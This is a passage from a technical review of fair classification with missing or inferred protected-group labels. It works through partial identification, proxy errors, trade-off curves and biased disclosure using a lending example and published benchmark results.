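The bottom row would look the same whether the classifier treated the real groups equally or favoured group 0 by 40 points. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study an auditor in this position. The auditor has two datasets. One contains decisions, outcomes and some features for guessing groups, such as surname and postcode. The other contains those features and people's groups. No record contains both a group and a decision. They prove that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine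 the usual gaps between groups, unless the features perfectly predict either the group or the decisions and outcomes.

The data do limit the gap in approval rates to a range. In guessed group 1, 40 of the 50 people belong to real group 1 and 20 of the 50 get approval, so at least 40 + 20 − 50 = 10 people and at most 20 must be both. In guessed group 0, the corresponding number is between 0 and 10. Real group 1 therefore has between 10 and 30 approvals in total, and the gap can be anything from −40 to +40 percentage points. Kallus and colleagues give formulas that apply this reasoning to every combination of features and produce the narrowest range the data allow. The ranges were wide in their study of mortgage lending, which used location and income, and narrow in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which used genetic data.

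Unlike this auditor, the lender knows the ethnicity, repayment record and classifier's decision for each of 2,000 borrowers, so it can estimate the true gap directly, although the small sample makes the estimate noisy.

### Why the errors are rarely independent

Independence is plausible when the two models use unrelated information. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) gives the example of guessing gender from height while predicting aptitude for a job from grades. Pseudo-labelling, however, usually feeds the same features to both models. If group 1 is poorer on average and a loan application asks for income and postcode, a high income and an address in a rich area lead the group classifier to place a member of group 1 in group 0, and lead the main classifier to approve that person as a safe borrower.

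Random errors don't have this problem because they are unrelated to income. This probably explains why errors that depended on a person's appearance did more harm than random ones in the oracle experiment on UTKFace.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that related errors can also exaggerate a gap. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and a poor one has 30 of group a and 70 of group b. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b, a true gap of 40 points. Someone who guesses each person's group from the neighbourhood's majority would find a gap of 100 points.

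In another version, the bank slightly favours group b within each neighbourhood. The true gap is then 10 points and the guessed gap is 46. The paper proves that such errors have two sources. Real groups may have different approval rates even where the guess is the same, and approval rates within one real group may vary with how confident the guess is. The two sources can offset each other, so a confidence threshold that happens to give an accurate gap on one dataset may not on another.

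Fairness training can also create dependence that wasn't there before. The independence condition has to hold for the finished classifier, and a penalty on guessed groups rewards changes that follow the guesses. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove with a counterexample that demographic parity for the most likely group does not imply parity for the real one. The example has two equally large groups and scores between 0 and 1:

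- In group 1, 80 percent of scores lie evenly between 0 and 0.5, and 20 percent between 0.75 and 1.
- In group 0, 60 percent lie evenly between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40 percent between 0.75 and 1.

The best guess is group 1 for scores up to 0.5 and group 0 for higher scores, which is right for 90 percent of people. The smallest correction that gives both guessed groups the same distribution of scores adds 0.3 to every score up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every higher score. Each guessed group's scores are then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. A lender that approved everyone above 0.55 would approve half of each guessed group, but 60 percent of real group 1 and 40 percent of real group 0. The guess puts group 1's high scorers in group 0, so the correction raises the rest of group 1 as if the group had no high scorers.

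Generali Lince and colleagues call the result folklore and include a proof because they couldn't find a precise reference. They also show that designing a fair rule for known groups and then giving it guessed groups fails. In a similar example, the rule put 25 percent of one real group and 50 percent of the other in the top half of its score range.

### What a correction achieves with wrong groups

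A theorem by Awasthi and colleagues guarantees some improvement in fairness if the errors in the guessed groups are independent. It concerns a 2016 method by Hardt and co-authors that randomly overrides some of a finished classifier's decisions. The probability of an override depends on the person's group and the original decision. The method chooses these probabilities so that equalized odds holds with as few wrong decisions as possible. The theorem assumes that some group labels are wrong when the method chooses the probabilities, but that all are right when it applies them to new people.

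The theorem makes two assumptions. First, among people with the same real group and outcome, the original decision must be independent of the recorded group. Second, within each outcome, the two groups' error rates must each be below 100 percent and add up to no more than 100 percent. The gap after the correction is then at most the original gap times one minus the multiplier derived above. With a multiplier of 0.55, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 9 or less. Errors in the recorded groups make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the method corrects too little and some gap can remain.

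A small departure from independence can reverse the effect. In a counterexample from the same paper, the classifier approves 65 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1 among people with a favourable outcome. If 15 percent of the people it refuses in group 0, only 5.25 percent of that group, are labelled as group 1, group 0's apparent approval rate rises to 68.6 percent and group 1's falls to 57.0 percent. The gap then appears to be almost 12 points instead of 5. To close it, the method withdraws about 17 percent of group 0's approvals, which lowers that group's true rate to 54 percent, 6 points below group 1's.

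By contrast, if the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, the theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks for any share of random errors below 50 percent. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested the method on a survey of drug use with 1,885 participants. They guessed gender from scores for neuroticism and agreeableness. Although 40 percent of the guesses were wrong, the errors were nearly independent of the classifier's decisions. When the classifier predicted amphetamine use, the correction narrowed the gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 points among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample. In a separate test on the Adult data, they assigned wrong groups only to people whose outcomes the classifier had mispredicted.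 The gap then grew sharply even at moderate error levels.

### Guarding against the worst case

Bharti and colleagues calculate, without assuming independence, the largest gaps in equalized odds that are compatible with the guessed groups' approval rates and the group classifier's error rates. Their method requires only that wrong guesses be fairly rare. For every guessed group and outcome, the number of people approved and the number refused must each be at least the total number of people wrongly placed in that group. A developer can check this condition, unlike independence, without data that record both true groups and outcomes for the same people.

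The guarantee is weak unless the guesses are very accurate. Suppose the four combinations of guessed group and outcome are equally common, and the group classifier mistakes each group for the other equally often. Equalizing the guessed groups then minimizes the worst-case gap between the real groups, which by their formula is four times the share of wrong guesses. That worst case is 8 points if 2 percent of the guesses are wrong, and 80 points if 20 percent are.

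If the group classifier makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, equalizing error rates between the guessed groups no longer gives the smallest worst-case gap between the real groups. In a simulation where 4 percent of the guesses were wrong, all in the same direction, equalizing made the worst-case gap in false positive rates larger than it was with no correction. Bharti and colleagues propose a correction that deliberately leaves a small gap between the guessed groups. They tested it on a classifier that detects abnormal findings in CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays. The group classifier guessed the patient's sex and was wrong in 2.3 percent of cases. The correction lowered the guaranteed maximum gap in true positive rates from about 10 to 6 percentage points.

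The actual gap, however, was smaller when they just equalized the guessed groups. They argue that a developer without real group labels could not have known this. The lender can estimate the actual gap from its 2,000 labelled records, so it has less reason to minimize the worst-case gap.

### Why probabilities work better than labels

In the example with the hidden 40-point gap, the group classifier might have produced accurate probabilities and lost the information by rounding them. The following four kinds of applicant produce the same table of approvals.

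| Applicants | Chance of group 1 | Guess | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | group 1 | approved |
| 30 | 67% | group 1 | refused |
| 20 | 50% | group 0 (tie) | approved |
| 30 | 0% | group 0 | refused |

Group 1 has 50 expected members, of whom 20 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 30 are approved. Its approval rate is 60 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other group. Using the probabilities instead of the guesses therefore shows the full gap of 40 percentage points.

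Chen and colleagues prove when this kind of averaging works for demographic parity. Its error depends on how strongly group membership and the decision vary together among people with the same features. The error is zero for a classifier that uses the same form as the group classifier, as in the earlier example with 200 applicants, but it may not be zero for a loan officer who knows more about the applicants than their postcode. In the neighbourhood example, averaging gives the correct 40 points when the bank treats neighbours equally. When the bank favours group b within each neighbourhood, averaging gives 18 points instead of the correct 10, still much closer than the 46 points from guesses.

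Shared features therefore tend to break the independence that hard labels need, but they make averaging exact if the probabilities are accurate.

Fairness definitions that involve the outcome need a further assumption. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) focus on equal error rates between groups. They replace each group label with a number, the proxy, and calculate each group's error rate by weighting people by it. The true probability of membership given the features is a perfect proxy if group and outcome are independent given the features, which holds, for example, when the features fully determine the outcome. But learning that probability for every combination of features would generally take far too much data.

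Diana and colleagues therefore require only *multiaccuracy*. Roughly speaking, for each classifier in a chosen family, the average proxy among the people it misclassifies must match the real group's share of those people. The proxy can be inaccurate for individuals as long as these averages are right, so the condition can hold even when the group is hard to predict. If every weighted error rate is within α of the true rate, equalizing the weighted rates keeps the groups' true error rates within 2α of each other.

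For demographic parity, the proxy's average among the people each classifier approves must equal the share of them who belong to group 1. In the 100-person example, the guesses are 80 percent accurate. A proxy based only on that accuracy would be 0.8 for everyone in guessed group 1 and 0.2 for everyone else. It would average 0.5 among the approved applicants, although 75 percent of them belong to group 1. A multiaccurate proxy would have to average 0.75 among them.

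The method requires the developer to choose the family of classifiers before training the proxy. For error rates, it also requires either target labels on the group-labelled examples or an assumption about what kind of rule determines the outcomes. The lender has the target labels, but Kenfack and colleagues observe that such proxies still give a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than real group labels.

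Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, examines how rounding affects an estimated difference between groups and its confidence interval. The analysis assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the outcome is unrelated to them once the real group and any control variables are known. Under these assumptions, regressing the outcome on the probabilities recovers the true difference, but regressing it on the most likely group generally does not. With two groups and no control variables, the distortion is the same multiplier as in the shrinkage formula. With more groups, it becomes a matrix, and rounding can distort some comparisons far more than others. Kurbucz found this uneven distortion in audits of three real datasets, including Adult.

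Rounding to the most likely group can also make the wrong answer look more certain. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the interval based on the most likely group was 39 percent narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1 percent of the time. The paper also cites a study of North Carolina voter records in which a commercial file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 points. Dong and colleagues, who did the study, attribute 11.9 of those points to using the most likely group.

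Averaging and regression can give different gaps, though, even when the probabilities are accurate. In the four-row table, regressing the decisions on the probabilities would give a gap of 75 points instead of 40, because approval depends on the features even among people of the same group.

### Estimating the error rate from the labelled examples

In the favourable case, a developer needs to know the multiplier only if they tolerate a small gap, because the limit on the guessed gap must then shrink by the multiplier, as it did with random labels. If they want no gap, the multiplier doesn't matter, because zero times any multiplier is zero.

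Developers who use methods for noisy group labels therefore need to know how noisy the labels are. Lamy and colleagues use the error rates to set this limit, and Celis and three co-authors (2021) build them into the fairness constraints. Serena Wang and co-authors (2020) enforce fairness for every possible set of true groups within some distance of the recorded ones, so the developer must know how large that distance could be. Awasthi and colleagues analyse an existing method without changing it, partly because developers often lack this information.

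The lender can estimate the multiplier from its labelled records. It could set aside 400 of the 2,000, train neither model on them, and count how often the group classifier is right. If the classifier guesses each group 200 times and is right for 80 percent of one set of guesses and 75 percent of the other, the estimated multiplier is 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.04. A guessed gap of 11 points would then mean a true gap of roughly 17 to 24 points. For equalized odds, the lender would have to count separately for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted, which leaves fewer records for each estimate. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small set of correct labels more directly. Its method, FairSP, uses them to learn how to correct the noisy labels, then trains the classifier adversarially on the correct and corrected labels together.

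The lender can also use the 400 records to test independence by comparing, within each real group, the approval rates of people whose group was guessed correctly and people whose group was guessed wrongly. In the 100-person example, these rates are 50 and 100 percent for group 1, so the test would reveal the problem.

The lender could also ignore the guesses and measure the real demographic parity gap on the 400 records, with a standard error of about 5 points. Using guesses for 18,000 new applicants and correcting for the multiplier would reduce the standard error to about 2 points, but only if the errors are independent. The 400 records contain about 90 wrong guesses, which is enough to detect a violation of independence as large as the one in the example, but not a small one.

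## How much accuracy does a smaller gap cost when labels are scarce?

A lender can close every gap defined so far without any group labels by tossing a coin for each application. Both groups then have the same chance of approval, whether or not they would repay. Giving everyone the same answer also works, as Jung and colleagues point out, but both classifiers are useless.

A *trade-off curve* plots accuracy against the gap for models trained with the same method but many different values of λ. One method beats another if it is more accurate at every size of gap. Comparing single models can mislead, because the model with the smaller gap and lower accuracy may lie further along the same curve.

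Coin tosses also provide a minimum standard for fairness methods on tasks with two outcomes. Suppose a developer replaces the classifier's decisions with coin tosses for a random share s of people. The gap shrinks to (1 − s) times its old size, and accuracy moves a fraction s of the way towards 50 percent. With s = 0.5, for example, a classifier with 70 percent accuracy and a gap of 20 points drops to 60 percent accuracy and a gap of 10 points. Coin tosses need no group labels, so a method that uses them is only worthwhile if it is more accurate at the same gap.

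### The best possible curve

At the other extreme is the best curve that any classifier could achieve. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, derive it for two outcomes and two groups. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50 percent. To narrow the demographic parity gap at the lowest cost in accuracy, the rule needs a different threshold for each group:

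threshold for the group with more approvals = 1/2 + λ / (2 × that group's share of applicants)

threshold for the other group = 1/2 − λ / (2 × that group's share of applicants)

With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 60 and 40 percent. The first small shifts in the thresholds barely reduce accuracy. Approving someone with a 49 percent chance of repaying, instead of refusing them, raises the chance of a wrong decision from 49 to 51 percent. For someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying, it raises that chance from 40 to 60 percent. Accuracy therefore falls slowly near plain training and faster as the gap approaches zero, so two methods that stop at different gaps can differ a lot in accuracy without either being better.

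This rule uses the applicant's group to make decisions, which the lender's classifier can't do. A classifier without that information can't do better than this rule, so the curve is still a valid upper limit.

Estimating the curve requires only each person's group and an accurate probability of the outcome. If the lender used 1,000 labelled borrowers to set the thresholds, with equal groups and λ = 0.1, the bound that Sharma and colleagues prove would limit the bias in each threshold to about 0.6 percentage points. The bound assumes exact probabilities, but their estimate also worked as a limit on the Adult dataset when the probabilities came from logistic regression. A developer with few group labels could find out roughly how much improvement is still possible.

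### Choosing one model from the curve

Most papers report one model per method, so their results depend on how they choose it. Jung and colleagues choose the model with the smallest ΔM among those that keep at least a set share of plain training's accuracy, normally 95 percent but 90 percent on COMPAS.

This rule lets every method give up some accuracy for a smaller gap, so slightly lower accuracy isn't evidence against a method. But the amount of accuracy a method is allowed to lose can decide which method wins. In the census study described earlier, Tomar accepts a method only if its accuracy is within one percentage point of plain training's. A method that closed most of the gap while losing three points of accuracy could win under the 95 percent rule but would be ineligible under Tomar's.

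Applying either rule also requires group labels. With 10 percent of COMPAS labelled, a developer has about 500 defendants with a known group. If the developer sets aside 100 of them to compare values of λ, each combination of group and outcome has about 25 defendants. At 64 percent accuracy, the standard error of a gap between two of these combinations is 13.6 points, about as large as the gaps in the next table. Using the same defendants for every λ cancels part of the error, but the developer could still easily choose a poor λ.

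### COMPAS with a tenth of the group labels

The table gives accuracy, then ΔM, for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, averaged over four runs. In every row but the first, 10 percent of the training examples have group labels.

| Strategy | MFD | FairHSIC | LBC | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All group labels | 62.3 / 7.2 | 63.9 / 9.7 | 61.7 / 7.3 | 63.5 / 12.7 |
| Labelled-only | 60.0 / 7.2 | 59.0 / 9.4 | 58.8 / 11.0 | 57.5 / 8.5 |
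| Random labels | 64.9 / 18.4 | 63.1 / 15.0 | 66.8 / 22.9 | 64.7 / 15.7 |
| Pseudo-labels | 64.3 / 15.6 | 63.8 / 16.5 | 66.1 / 20.0 | 65.8 / 19.6 |
| CGL | 63.6 / 13.6 | 63.6 / 14.4 | 65.8 / 18.9 | 63.8 / 13.2 |

When only a tenth of the group labels are available, labelled-only training gives the lowest ΔM for all four methods. With FairHSIC, its ΔM is 9.4 and its accuracy is 59.0 percent, against 14.4 and 63.6 percent for CGL. Deciding 35 percent of cases by coin toss would give CGL's model about the same result, with a ΔM of 9.4 and an accuracy of 58.8 percent.

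By the same calculation, CGL reaches 59.2 percent with LBC and 58.9 percent with adversarial debiasing, slightly above labelled-only training at the same ΔM. Labelled-only training beats the coin tosses only with MFD, by 2.8 points, and with four runs that difference could be due to chance.

The small gaps probably don't come from a strong fairness penalty either. The most accurate model in these tables reaches 66.8 percent. If plain training does about as well, the accuracy floor is roughly 60 percent, and labelled-only training falls below it with every method. In that case, Jung and colleagues would have reported its most accurate model rather than its fairest. With MFD, the ΔM of labelled-only training rises from 7.2 with all the labels to 17.1 with half of them, then falls back to 7.2 at 10 percent as accuracy drops. A classifier that has learned little about reoffending is unlikely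 to treat the groups very differently.

Among strategies that keep all the target labels, having fewer group labels worsens the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With FairHSIC, CGL with 10 percent of the group labels is about as accurate as training with all of them, but its ΔM is almost 5 points larger. Jung and colleagues couldn't make the gap as small as it was with all the group labels, even after retuning the penalty for the smaller number of labels, which Shkabrii and colleagues didn't do in their CelebA test.

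CGL has a smaller ΔM than plain pseudo-labels in all 12 comparisons on COMPAS with MFD, FairHSIC and LBC, by 0.1 to 3.8 points. It is also less accurate in 11 of the 12, so these figures alone can't show that it offers a better trade-off. Jung and colleagues therefore plotted trade-off curves for both methods, using MFD with group labels on 10 percent of the examples, and CGL's curve was better. This is stronger evidence than comparing two single models, but it covers only one fairness method and one group-label ratio.

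In the plot, accuracy falls from roughly 67 to 63 percent as ΔM falls from 22 to 14 points, a reduction of about two points of ΔM for each point of accuracy lost. Replacing some predictions with coin tosses would have lowered ΔM to about 17 points for the same loss of accuracy, which is more than half of the improvement.

Adversarial debiasing is the exception to CGL's good record. Here are the ΔM values at each ratio:

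| Group-label ratio | Labelled-only | Random labels | Pseudo-labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.3 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 14.4 | 13.5 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| 25% | 12.6 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 15.7 | 19.6 | 13.2 |

CGL never has the smallest ΔM here and wins only 5 of its 12 comparisons with other strategies, so the results don't support Jung and colleagues' claim that it is again fairer in most cases. At 25 percent it has the largest ΔM, which they attribute to the method's sensitivity to wrong group labels. Yet at 10 percent, where the guessed labels should be worse, CGL clearly beats pseudo-labels. This reversal looks more like unstable training than a real effect of the ratio.

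COMPAS is a difficult dataset for such comparisons. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) also finds a sharp trade-off on it and suggests that the dataset's small size lets powerful classifiers learn accidental patterns.

On Adult, Jung and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1 percent and found that CGL was mostly the fairest strategy. The choice of strategy matters less with LBC, where the plotted values of ΔM all lie between roughly 6.5 and 7.5 points, than with MFD and FairHSIC, where they range from about 5 to more than 15.

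### Can guessed groups be better than true ones?

Kenfack and colleagues report that FairDSR, which applies the fairness constraint mainly to people whose group it can predict confidently, often beats training with everyone's true group label. If so, a developer might do better with a few group labels than with all of them.

In these experiments, 20 percent of each dataset had group labels. Of the rest, 70 percent was used to train the main classifier and 30 percent to test it. The main classifier was a logistic regression trained with the exponentiated gradient method. The table gives accuracy, then the demographic parity gap in percentage points, both averaged over seven runs.

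| Training | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA | LSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.1 / 17.1 | 68.1 / 28.5 | 80.3 / 17.6 | 79.3 / 1.4 |
| True groups | 82.9 / 0.5 | 63.4 / 3.2 | 78.2 / 0.8 | 79.6 / 0.4 |
| Predicted groups for everyone | 82.9 / 0.9 | 63.4 / 4.9 | 80.0 / 0.8 | 79.2 / 1.8 |
| CGL | 83.4 / 0.9 | 61.2 / 3.2 | 78.2 / 0.8 | 76.5 / 0.5 |
| FairDSR, uncertain people dropped | 83.0 / 0.7 | 67.6 / 8.5 | 79.3 / 0.3 | 80.5 / 0.1 |
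| FairDSR, uncertain people weighted less | 84.6 / 3.2 | 67.2 / 2.7 | 79.9 / 3.8 | 80.6 / 0.8 |

On COMPAS, the weighted variant has about the same gap as the model trained on true groups and is 3.8 points more accurate, far more than the variation between runs can explain. On Adult, it is 1.7 points more accurate but has a larger gap, so neither model is better on both measures.

The advantage on COMPAS doesn't extend to the other fairness definitions. The weighted variant has an equal opportunity gap of 6.9 points and an equalized odds gap of 8.3, compared with 3.9 and 4.1 for true groups. Kenfack and colleagues define the equalized odds gap as the equal opportunity gap plus the gap in false positive rates, so it can't be smaller than the equal opportunity gap. But on Adult with true groups, they report 1.7 points for equalized odds and 2.1 for equal opportunity. These two figures can't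 describe the same models, so the single accuracy figure in each row may not apply to every gap.

In principle, guessed groups can't beat true ones, because any logistic regression that FairDSR finds is also available to a developer who trains on true groups. If the guesses led to a better model, training on true groups must have missed the best one. Another experiment in the paper suggests that training on true groups can miss the best model. When Kenfack and colleagues replaced the logistic regression on Adult with a small neural network, accuracy with true groups fell from 82.9 to 80.1 percent at nearly the same gap. But the network can reproduce any logistic regression, so its best model must be at least as good. The true-group results are therefore a weak benchmark for FairDSR.

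Three differences could explain why FairDSR came closer to the best model. It drops or down-weights some people, it has an extra setting to tune, and it may enforce fairness less strictly.

Giving less weight to people whose predicted group is uncertain seems to matter most. On Adult and COMPAS, using predicted groups for everyone gives the same accuracy as using true groups and a slightly larger gap. Results improve only when the uncertain predictions get less weight. On CelebA, using predicted groups for everyone does seem to help, raising accuracy by 1.8 points at the same gap. But the paper reports that gap as 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 3.6, which is impossible for seven values that can't be negative.

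The obvious test would be to keep FairDSR's selection and weights but use the true groups instead of guessed ones. Kenfack and colleagues don't report this test, though they suggest using FairDSR even when every group is known. Their suggestion would make sense if the selection helps and guessing the groups doesn't.

Uneven tuning may also have contributed. Kenfack and colleagues tuned FairDSR's uncertainty threshold for each dataset. Training on true groups has no such threshold, so FairDSR had more chances to score well.

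Kenfack and colleagues trained each method in the table to make its gap as small as possible. This pushes training with true group labels to the point where reducing the gap further loses a lot of accuracy. That could explain much of the weighted variant's extra accuracy on Adult, where its gap stays at 3.2 points, but not on COMPAS, where the gaps are about equal. They also plotted whole curves for random forests, and FairDSR still did better than training with true groups. With adversarial debiasing on COMPAS, true groups did better. FairDSR's advantage therefore depends on the training method and isn't a reason for a developer to stop collecting group labels.

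Kenfack and colleagues also repeated the Adult experiment with group labels for 15, 10, 5 and 3 percent of the data. Even at 5 percent, or about 2,400 people, FairDSR lost only a little accuracy, kept its gaps small and had a better trade-off between accuracy and gap size than using predicted groups for everyone. They published these results only as curves. Sex is easy to predict on Adult, so 5 percent may not be enough when the group is harder to predict.

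### Who pays for the smaller gap?

Even a full trade-off curve does not show who gains and who loses. In the lender's original table, approval rates among people who repaid differed by 20 points between the two groups. The lender could close this gap by approving ten more of these people in group 1, or by refusing twelve more in group 0, which would help nobody in group 1.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term *levelling down* for making the better-off group worse off only to reduce the gap between groups. It argues that the usual fairness measures encourage this because a model can score well on them however it achieves equality. Even the most accurate way of equalizing approval rates among people who repay usually raises the lower rate and reduces the higher one.

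Tomar found that the equalized odds correction by Hardt and co-authors severely reduced accuracy, by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. When Tomar gave both outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination. Every group lost accuracy, including the people the correction was meant to help, because the correction can't give all groups a better balance of errors than the least predictable group can reach, so it has to bring the others down to that level.

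Only 1.7 percent of the cases in which the correction narrowed a race or sex gap were within one point of plain training's accuracy, so an accuracy floor at that level would have excluded nearly all of these models. The other fairness methods in the study did not show the same pattern. Tomar pooled the results across different shares of missing labels, so we can't tell from them whether scarce labels make levelling down more likely.

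The UTKFace results give a partial answer because overall accuracy on the balanced test set is the simple average of accuracy across the 12 combinations of ethnicity and age class. With 10 percent of the group labels, MFD with CGL raised that average by 1.9 points over plain training and lowered ΔM by 11.7 points. Some combinations must therefore have gained accuracy, so levelling down alone can't explain the smaller gap. Training on only the labelled examples reduced ΔM by just 3 points and made average accuracy much worse.

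With only 163 group labels, Zhou and colleagues used FairNet to raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA by about four points without reducing overall accuracy. Scarce labels therefore don't force a developer to narrow the gap by lowering accuracy for other groups, at least when the worst-off group is easy to detect.

Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta built under a legal settlement to make the audience for certain ads more balanced. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, an outcome the settlement's measures do not prevent.

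One remedy is to require that no group end up worse off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires each group's error to be no higher than under the original classifier. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) has the same goal but uses groups inferred by a classifier. It proves a limit on how much worse the result can be than with the true groups. This limit grows as the people in each inferred group differ more from those in the true group, so it guarantees little when the inferred groups are inaccurate.

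The lender can check for harm on the 400 labelled borrowers it set aside. Suppose 200 of them belong to group 1, and the fair and plain classifiers disagree about 20 of those. If the fair classifier is wrong about 14 and right about 6, group 1 has lost 4 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of about 2.2. With this check, the lender would detect a large loss to either group but could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

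## What if the people with group labels are not typical?

Most experiments on partly labelled data delete group labels at random, but real people choose whether to give theirs. The 2,000 borrowers who stated their ethnicity may differ from the 18,000 who didn't, and some methods then fail in ways that experiments with random deletion can't detect.

*Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data* (Zhang and Long, 2021) applies statisticians' three categories of missing data to measuring fairness. Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance that one is missing has nothing to do with the person. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on information the record contains, and *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing value itself. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which deals with job applicants who volunteer their group data for fairness checks,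 calls the first category nearly impossible in that setting. For example, more educated applicants may volunteer more often. If equally educated applicants volunteer equally often whatever their group, the labels are still missing at random. But if members of one group hold back because of their group, the labels are missing not at random.

### When disclosure depends only on the group

Suppose a lender has 20,000 borrowers, split equally between two groups, and 30 percent of group 0 and 10 percent of group 1 state their ethnicity. The lender then has 3,000 labels from group 0 and 1,000 from group 1, so the labelled set is 75 percent group 0.

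The borrowers who answered are still a random sample of their own group, so estimates of each group's approval and error rates, and of the gaps between groups, are unbiased. A partial penalty that averages within each group is therefore still based on an unbiased estimate of the gap, although group 1's rate is about 1.7 times as noisy as group 0's because it is estimated from a third as many people.

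Methods that guess groups have a bigger problem. The group classifier learns from data in which group 0 is three times as common as group 1, but the lender then applies it to the 16,000 people who didn't answer, 9,000 of whom belong to group 1.

| Chance of group 1, judging by the form | Group classifier's estimate | Correct chance for someone who didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 30% |
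| 50% | 25% | 56% |
| 75% | 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 75% | 92% |

Rounding to the most likely group would put a borrower in group 0 whenever their form suggests less than a 75 percent chance of group 1. Also, if the classifier recognizes 80 percent of each group, 57 percent of its guesses of group 1 are right among the labelled borrowers and 84 percent among the others, so the error rate for those guesses measured on the labelled borrowers doesn't apply to the others.

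Another problem with CGL is that it assigns people whose group is uncertain at random, using the group proportions among labelled people, which here puts three out of four in group 0. If it did this for every unlabelled borrower, the measured gap would only shrink, as it does when labels are missing completely at random. But CGL also makes confident guesses, which change the mix. Suppose that among borrowers who repaid, real labels and confident guesses put 2,500 people in each group, and the classifier approves 60 percent of both. It approves 40 percent of another 5,000 people whose group is uncertain. Splitting those people 75 to 25 at random gives apparent approval rates of 48 percent in group 0 and 53 percent in group 1, a gap created entirely by the random assignment. Using the combined proportions from real labels and confident guesses would avoid this.

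### When disclosure also depends on the outcome

Now suppose the lender asks for ethnicity after telling applicants its decision. In group 1, 80 percent of approved applicants answer but only 20 percent of refused ones do. In group 0, half of the approved applicants and half of the refused ones answer.

| | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, all applicants | 50 | 50 | 50% |
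| Group 1, those who answered | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Group 0, all applicants | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Group 0, those who answered | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Group 1 has a true disadvantage of 10 percentage points but an apparent advantage of 20. Adding more applicants with the same habits would make the estimate more precise but no less wrong. A fairness method that used these labels would also adjust approvals in the wrong direction. If it refused a quarter of the group 1 applicants that the lender now approves, the group's apparent approval rate would fall from 80 to 60 percent, and the apparent gap would close. The true rate would fall from 50 to 37.5 percent, and the real disadvantage would grow to 22.5 points.

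Measures that compare people with the same target label are less vulnerable to this bias. If disclosure depends only on group and repayment, then within each group, the borrowers who repaid and disclosed their group are a random sample of all who repaid. ΔM then stays unbiased, but the demographic parity gap does not. ΔM becomes biased too if disclosure also depends on something the classifier uses, such as income.

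If the lender knew the disclosure rates, it could correct the distortion by weighting each person who answered by one divided by the chance that someone like them answers. The 40 approved members of group 1 would count as 40 / 0.8 = 50 people and the 10 refused members as 10 / 0.2 = 50, which restores the true approval rate of 50 percent. If labels are missing at random, the lender can use a model to estimate these chances from the application forms and outcomes. If disclosure depends on the group itself, the lender needs further assumptions.

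Zhang and Long tested this kind of weighting on COMPAS, with men and women as the groups. They deleted features and outcomes instead of group labels, and estimated the accuracy gap between the groups from the records that remained complete. The table shows the average error of that estimate over 100 repeats, in percentage points.

| How the values went missing | No weights | Weights from logistic regression | True weights |
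|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| At random | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Not at random | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Estimated weights removed most of the avoidable error when values were missing at random, but hardly helped when they weren't. Even the true weights left an error of 3.8 points in that second case, probably because a few heavily weighted records dominated the estimate. Estimating weights is also risky because a developer can't count on choosing a model with the right form, as the logistic regression had for the missing-at-random case. Weights from a support vector machine produced an average error of 46.5 points.

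Zhang and Long also prove an upper bound on the error. One part measures how far the weighted records differ from the full population, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The other part is chance error, which shrinks as the number of complete records in the smaller group grows. In a simulation with 50,000 people per group and a true gap of about 13 points, the bound implied a gap between 0 and 25 points.

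### Learning who stays silent

Jiang and colleagues try to learn each group's disclosure rate together with the classifier. Their model, Fair-SS-VAE, treats the true group as hidden and the person's answer, or lack of one, as an imperfect record of it. In the lending example, 90 percent of group 1 and 70 percent of group 0 don't answer, so a missing answer would raise a borrower's chance of belonging to group 1 from 50 to 56 percent, as in the first table.

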